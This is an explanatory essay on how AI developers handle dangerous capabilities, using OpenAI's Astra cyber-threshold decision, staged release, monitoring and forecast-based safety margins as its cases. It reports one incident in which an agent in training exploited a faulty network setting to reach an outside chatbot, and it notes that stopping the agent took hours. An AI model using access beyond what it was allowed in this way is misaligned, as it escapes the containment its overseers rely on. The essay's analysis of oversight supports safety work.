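On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in a model called Astra. On 18 August it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest model intended for release, and had put its largest planned training run on hold. By 1 September it had more evidence, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concludes that the model meets the Critical threshold because, with the right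 tools, it can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

In this case the margin gave OpenAI more than three weeks to prepare before the evidence was clear. But one correct warning doesn't show how often such margins will cause unnecessary delays. Estimating that would require OpenAI to publish every case in which it assumed a model had crossed a threshold, and the results of later tests.

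OpenAI also began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework after Astra came close to the Critical threshold, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The company was still using the existing thresholds when it classified Astra in September. Constantin also reports that new monitoring adds about 20% to OpenAI's computing costs, so precautions can be expensive even when they cause no delay.

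### Releasing a model in stages

Staged release lets a developer learn from real use before the whole public has access. If a model answers n queries without showing a certain behaviour, the developer can be 95% confident that the behaviour's rate is below about 3/n. If the next stage has ten times as many queries, the developer should expect no more than about 30 cases, provided the new queries resemble the old ones. With a thousand times as many, that limit rises to about 3,000. Smaller steps therefore reduce the harm an unseen behaviour could do before anyone notices it.

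In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out three stages. A model can move to the next one only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards:

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections | Checks before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, on isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring | Whether the model behaves as intended, and how easily people can monitor it |
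| Internal use | Employees, in their normal work | Training to behave as intended, filters for dangerous requests, monitoring | Wider safety tests and simulated attacks, plus outside testing for the most capable models |
| Public release | People and organisations | The same training and filters, plus investigations after the event | None |

Moving a model from research to internal use is a large step, even though it still has few users, because the model gains access to the internet and to the company's messages and source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that before this step, OpenAI replays records of real programming work to see how the model tends to behave. Before public release, it reviews the alerts from the internal stage for signs that the behaviour has changed. These records are closer to real use than most test questions, though employees are less likely than the public to include people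 trying to misuse the model.

A model can also do more in research than it will after release. OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Tests of a single agent could miss what such a group can do, so the review at each stage should cover the largest use planned for that stage, whether or not the public will have access.

Stages are useful only if the developer can act on what it learns. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but stopping the work took another two and a half hours. OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. A developer can also limit the most dangerous abilities to vetted users, as OpenAI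 does in its programmes for cyber defence and the life sciences. Neither measure works once people have downloaded a model's parameters, so an open release needs a larger safety margin from the start.

### Can fear of unseen abilities justify any delay?

No test can prove that a model lacks an ability, because a better prompt or a longer attempt might still bring it out. A regulator who demanded certainty could always ask for another test, and no model would ever pass. The same argument would justify a delay of any length, so regulators can't use it to decide how long to wait.

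Developers can set a limit by basing the margin on forecast errors they have measured. Suppose a developer has made 19 forecasts of test scores, and the worst was 11 points too low. If the next forecast is of the same kind, there is a 1 in 20 chance that it will be too low by more than that. The developer can then add 11 points to each new forecast and compare the total with the danger threshold. If the threshold is 50%, a forecast of 35% becomes 46%, so training can continue with the usual checks. A forecast of 42% becomes 53%, so the developer should prepare safeguards as though the model will cross the threshold.

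This margin can shrink as forecasts improve. The Apple team's forecasts extrapolated across a small gap in compute and missed by two points on average, while those for OLMo 2 extrapolated across a much larger gap and were 10 and 11 points too low on two science tests. A developer who finds an 11-point margin too restrictive can train a larger pilot to narrow the gap. The dispute about delay then depends on whether a smaller margin is worth the cost of another run.

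This method has limits. Few developers have made 19 comparable forecasts of a dangerous ability, and a record based on science questions may not apply to hacking. A new training method could also make past errors irrelevant, and nobody can calculate a margin for an ability that nobody has thought to test. For such abilities, isolation, monitoring and staged release offer better protection because they can limit the damage from behaviour the developer did not predict. OpenAI similarly thinks that monitoring after release may address harmful manipulation, such as campaigns to influence elections, better than tests beforehand.

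Some of the delay also comes from starting late. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends doing risk management work before the final training run, which reduces the burden. A company can choose thresholds, build tests and record its forecasts while the pilots are running. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) goes further, arguing that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI wants these documents to become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, but accepts that new abilities at each level of capability make the same rigour hard to achieve.

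Competition makes it harder to hold to any margin. OpenAI allows itself to reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, provided the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. A regulator could reduce this pressure by applying the same rule to every company. It could require each one to register its forecasts before training ends, as OpenAI did for GPT-4's coding score, and to publish the errors afterwards. Companies that had often underestimated their models would then need a larger margin than those with a good record.
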